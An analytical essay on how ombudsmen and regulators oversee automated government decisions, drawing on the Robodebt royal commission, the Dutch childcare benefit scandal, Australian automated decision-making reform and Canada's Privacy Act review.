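The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made five recommendations about the Ombudsman. A useful test of each is what it would have changed in 2017.

| Recommendation | What it might have changed |
|---|---|
| Agency heads and staff must use their best endeavours to assist the Ombudsman | Officials who knew about the 2014 advice would have had a legal duty to help the office find it |
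| The Ombudsman gets access to records equivalent to the Auditor-General's | Investigators could have searched for the advice themselves |
| An agency's legal division oversees its response to an own-motion investigation | A lawyer might have noticed that the response left something out |
| The Ombudsman keeps a log of communications with the agency | It would have been easier to prove who had asked for what |
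| The Ombudsman can refer questions to the new federal tribunal | Little, because Glenn could already have gone to the old one |

Parliament has legislated for the first two, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Oversight Legislation Amendment (Robodebt Royal Commission Response and Other Measures) Bill 2024* (2024). Neither lets the office fine an agency or suspend a scheme.

The changes address the office's problem in 2017, which was mostly a lack of information. They do less about its reluctance to use what it knew. No statute can make an ombudsman publish uncomfortable findings, although the royal commission's criticism may influence the next one. In 2025 the office stated plainly that 985 cancellations of job seekers' payments were contrary to law. The NSW Ombudsman had also hired barristers to examine the garnishee orders when the agency saw no need for outside advice.

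### What the Dutch fines added

The Dutch childcare benefit scandal allows a rough comparison, because both kinds of office investigated it. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the harsh treatment that had hurt the parents, four years before the data protection authority fined the finance minister €2.75 million. But his criticism did not end the scandal quickly. The authority's inquiry was slower and covered only the use of personal information, but it established facts that the Tax Administration had denied.

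The fine seems to have changed little. By April 2020 the benefits office had dropped nationality from its risk model, for unrelated reasons, and deleted almost all the second nationalities it had recorded. The authority's investigation was already under way and may have prompted the deletion, but the fine came too late to do so. The Dutch cabinet also resigned over the scandal in January 2021, ten months before the authority fined anyone.

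The €2.75 million fine was also small. Divided among the roughly 583,000 households that received childcare benefit, it comes to less than €5 each, and the money did not go to them. A fine on a finance minister comes out of the public funds the minister manages. Such a fine might still deter other agencies, because officials don't want to explain one to Parliament, but the Dutch case can't show whether this one did.

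Binding orders to stop using a rule, correct a record or repay a debt would do more than fines for the people affected, and an agency couldn't treat such orders as a cost of doing business. Quebec's privacy regulator used this kind of power when it ordered a school service centre to inform parents about its dropout predictions. The objection that taxpayers would bear the cost is much weaker against such orders, because when the government repays money it took unlawfully, taxpayers lose only what they should never have had.

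### How many recommendations agencies implement

*Did They Do What They Said They Would?* (Anderson, 2022) counts how often agencies did what the Ombudsman's office recommended in ten reports published between July 2019 and June 2021. The review includes some Australian Capital Territory agencies because Iain Anderson is the Ombudsman for both the Commonwealth and the territory. Most of the reports were not about automation.

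| What happened to the recommendation | Number | Share of all 77 |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted and implemented | 32 | 42% |
| Accepted and partly implemented | 35 | 45% |
| Accepted but not implemented | 6 | 8% |
| Not accepted | 4 | 5% |

Anderson correctly reports, as the main figure, that agencies at least partly implemented 92% of the recommendations they had accepted. However, they only partly implemented more than half of that 92%. Agencies accepted 95% of the recommendations and fully implemented 42%.

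Agencies had a reasonable excuse for some of the gap. The office began checking in July 2021, when two of the ten reports were less than four months old and another five were less than a year old. The pandemic had also delayed some of the work. In the previous review, the office waited more than a year after publishing most of its reports before checking, and found that agencies had fully or partly implemented 98% of the recommendations they had accepted.

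Even with more time, a high rate would be hard to interpret. Of the 77 recommendations, 45 concerned policies and procedures, and an agency can often satisfy one of those by writing a new document. The office assessed the steps the agencies had taken. It is much harder to measure whether people then received better decisions.

The acceptance rate also depends on what the office asks for. Agencies respond to criticism before an Australian Ombudsman's report becomes final, and an office that wants a cooperative answer may soften a recommendation or drop it. In the Robodebt case, the office took the question of whether the scheme was lawful out of its report, so the agencies had no finding of unlawfulness to accept or reject. A rate of 95% could mean that agencies respect the Ombudsman, that the Ombudsman avoids asking for things they would refuse, or some of both.

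Neither review includes the 2017 and 2019 reports on Robodebt. Anderson explains that the government had already paused the programme, so a further check was unwarranted. This makes sense administratively, but it means the figures omit the office's most consequential investigation of an automated system. The later review does cover an April 2021 report on the Income Compliance Program, the official name for Robodebt.

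The review contains some evidence that following up with agencies works. Before completing it, the office sent agencies its preliminary views and told them what they still had to do, and some then did more. One gave a timetable for recommendations that it had previously only noted or partly accepted. That is encouraging for the aged-care investigation, where the health department "noted" the recommendation to let officials replace the tool's results. The office has tracked recommendations continuously since July 2021, which costs far less than litigation.

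These figures can't show whether penalties would work better, because no agency in the review faced any. A fairer test would compare similar recommendations and orders, issued to similar agencies, after the same amount of time.

### Who has the time and skill to investigate

An office needs technical staff to check a system properly, but how many depends on the system. For Robodebt, the most useful person would have been a good social security lawyer, because the arithmetic of income averaging is simple and the hard question was whether the law allowed it. For the ArriveCAN error, an investigator needed to understand how software saved and restored a form. A predictive model needs someone who can obtain past cases, measure errors for different groups and recognise when a department's accuracy figure is of little use.

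The body that the royal commission suggested for auditing automated decisions, whether new or part of an existing office, could do this work. A single specialist body would need only a few statisticians and programmers to examine every agency's systems, but it might treat legality as someone else's job. An ombudsman that could borrow those experts would probably combine their technical skill with attention to the law.

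Canada's Privacy Commissioner is better staffed than some comparable offices. According to Malone, it had 229 staff in 2025 and spent about C$36.9 million, roughly double the Information Commissioner's figures. About 40 people worked in its legal services and policy branch. These numbers do not show how many staff could examine an AI model, and the office also oversees private companies.

AI is also adding to the work of complaints bodies. John Allen, New Zealand's Chief Ombudsman, said in October 2026 that his investigators were seeing more complaints that appeared to come from AI, but he gave no figure for the increase. Some of these complaints are slow to investigate because they lack focus, dwell on minor details or contain inaccurate information, according to the Office of the Ombudsman's *Ombudsman's office releases new guidance on official information* (2026). AI tools can also cite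 laws and cases that don't exist. In Australia, Boughey writes in *Administrative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that language models have drastically increased the workload of many courts, tribunals and complaints bodies.

If 3,000 complaints a year each take an extra 20 minutes to understand, the office loses 1,000 hours, or more than half of one person's working year. It is likely to make up that time by starting fewer own-motion investigations, because no complainant is waiting for them.

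If AI makes complaints easier to write, they could rise everywhere, and the total would be a less useful early warning. Louise Macleod, a senior assistant Ombudsman, told the Robodebt royal commission that a rise in complaints is always a red flag for the office, and complaints prompted the 2017 investigation. An office could respond by counting complaints about each type of decision and looking for one that rises much faster than the rest.

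Better access is still a benefit. The man who was refused a rent supplement might not know what an ombudsman is. A chatbot could explain it, help him describe the back payment and suggest asking whether software had scored him. Allen acknowledges that AI can help people who struggle to express their concerns. He advises complainants to state who and what they are complaining about and what outcome they want. An online form that asks for these details would help with long complaints, whether a person or a chatbot wrote them.

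### Australia's planned law

The royal commission could also only make recommendations, so its report is another test of how governments respond. The Australian Government accepted, or accepted in principle, all 56 of the recommendations it counted. The new duty to assist the Ombudsman became law 19 months after the report was published in July 2023. The recommendation for a consistent legal framework for automated decisions has taken much longer.

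The commission's wording may be partly to blame. It said the Commonwealth "should consider legislative reform", which a government can accept without promising any particular law. The commission was firmer about the explanations, review rights and published rules people should have where agencies automate decisions.

The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2024) describes a public consultation that ran from November 2024 to January 2025. The department spoke to 46 interested parties and received more than 40 submissions. The Law Council of Australia's *Use of Automated Decision-making by Government* (2025) called a framework "imperative" because the government was relying more and more on automation. Brookes's *Govt urged to act on automated decision-making reform* reported that other experts thought the plan lacked ambition and foundational work. In 2026,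 iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reported that the Attorney-General would lead the regulation.

The Ombudsman asked for strict rules. Anderson (2025), in *Use of automated decision-making by government*, argued that the law should prohibit agencies from using software to make discretionary decisions. He considered an exception for agencies that could guarantee compliance with administrative law, but was not persuaded that any agency could give a binding guarantee, or one that included prompt compensation if the system failed. He also wanted:

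- safeguards for administrative actions that lead up to a decision, because agencies may underestimate how much those affect people;
- a plan for correcting errors on the same scale as the system that makes them, for example by waiving debts in bulk;
- independent oversight written into the framework from the start, instead of being left for later.

Anderson used *O'Brien*, a 2022 New South Wales case, to show what can go wrong when a vendor owns the software. Someone asked for information about a program that calculated private rental subsidies, and the request failed because the vendor had the information and the agency did not legally "hold" it. The fictional man refused a rent supplement could have the same problem. An ombudsman with a power like section 9 could demand the material from the vendor, but it would be better if the man could find out how his own subsidy was calculated without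 an ombudsman's help.

A complete ban on automating discretion would slow some decisions that favour the applicant, such as accepting a claim that arrived a day late, and people may prefer an instant yes to a careful one six weeks later. Parliament could let software grant requests under published criteria but require an official to consider every refusal. This would weaken the legal principle that Anderson defends, but it would keep his main protection for the people most likely to complain.

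On 7 September 2026 Kate Chaney, an independent member of Parliament, introduced her own bill. Her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) says it would require transparency about where agencies use automation, human oversight and override for high-risk decisions, and a right to fast review. Her main example was the aged-care tool. Getting a limited fix for that one programme had taken complaints, an Ombudsman's investigation and a revolt in the Senate, and she argued that governments should not wait for complaints before checking a system.

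The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* reports support from groups representing older people and people with disabilities. Patricia Sparrow of the Council on the Ageing said people need access to a real person who can change a decision. Ross Joyce of the Australian Federation of Disability Organisations was concerned about automated assessments in the national disability insurance scheme. Chaney also cites a survey of her own electorate in which more than 80% of respondents were uncomfortable with automated government decisions, though people who answer such a survey probably care more about the subject than most. As an independent, she needs the government's votes to get the bill through the House of Representatives.

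Such a law would not have stopped Robodebt if officials had treated it the way they treated the statute the scheme already broke. Publishing the averaging rule would have made it easier to challenge, but according to the Prime Minister's statement, legal experts and community organisations had repeatedly raised concerns while the scheme was running. Human override would have helped some people if officials had had time to use it and had not believed the rule was lawful. The right to a fast review would probably have mattered most, but only if a successful challenge to one debt had forced the agency to reconsider the others. Finland passed its law on automated decisions less than four years after its deputy ombudsman found the tax system unlawful, so a finding can contribute to legislation when a parliament is already concerned about the problem.

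### Canada's Privacy Act review

The Canadian government's review of the Privacy Act is broader and has less to do with automation. Privacy specialists cautiously support it, according to Malone. Its first proposal would make it easier for federal programmes to share and reuse personal information. Someone wrongly refused a benefit could have fewer forms to fill in as a result, or could have one wrong income figure copied to several departments.

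Another proposal would make a necessity test for collecting personal information legally binding, instead of advisory as it is now. FIPA's *Review of the Privacy Act* (2026), a submission from a British Columbian group that campaigns for privacy and open government, welcomes the test and makes several criticisms:

- The test leaves out proportionality, so a department would not separately have to show that the benefit justified the loss of privacy.
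- The proposals on AI deal with transparency and set no limits on its use. FIPA wants the necessity test, with proportionality added, to apply to automated decision systems.
- The law would require privacy impact assessments but leave their contents to government policy.
- Bill C-36, which Parliament received during the consultation, would change oversight and resources under the same Act, so people could not tell which version of the law they were commenting on.

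The first two criticisms are persuasive. Telling people that a model scored them is useful, but it doesn't stop a department from scoring them for a trivial reason. FIPA also wants the law to treat predictions about people as sensitive data, which would help with systems like the Quebec dropout tool. Its proposal to let people withdraw their consent to AI decisions is harder to apply because statutes often require departments to collect information, and in those cases there is no consent to withdraw. A right to ask for a human decision would achieve much the same without relying on consent.

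The review could also move some complaints to an office with binding powers. Someone who asks a department for their own score and gets no answer now complains to the Privacy Commissioner, who can recommend that the department release it. The government proposes to bring requests for personal information under the Access to Information Act. Malone expects these complaints to go to the Information Commissioner, who can issue orders.

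The Information Commissioner could give him a stronger remedy, but her office is slower. It received 3,626 complaints in 2025, and more than a tenth of the complaints in her caseload dated from before 2024. Some of her investigations have taken over ten years, and complainants can't go to court until she finishes. Canadians make about 75,000 requests for their own information each year, so her workload would grow a lot if even a small share of them led to complaints. Malone wants her office to have a larger budget, deadlines for investigations, and the power to sanction officials who flout the access law. Such sanctions would answer the objection that taxpayers pay the fines, because the officials would bear the penalty themselves.

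Court cases involving the Information Commissioner rose from none in 2021 to 13 in 2023 and 29 in 2025, by Malone's count. Some are the Commissioner's own applications to enforce her orders, so an order evidently does not guarantee compliance. The litigation is expensive and slow, which is a fair argument against giving every ombudsman the power to issue orders. But an institution that challenges an order has to defend its position before a judge, who can settle the matter, whereas it can reject a recommendation just by writing a letter.
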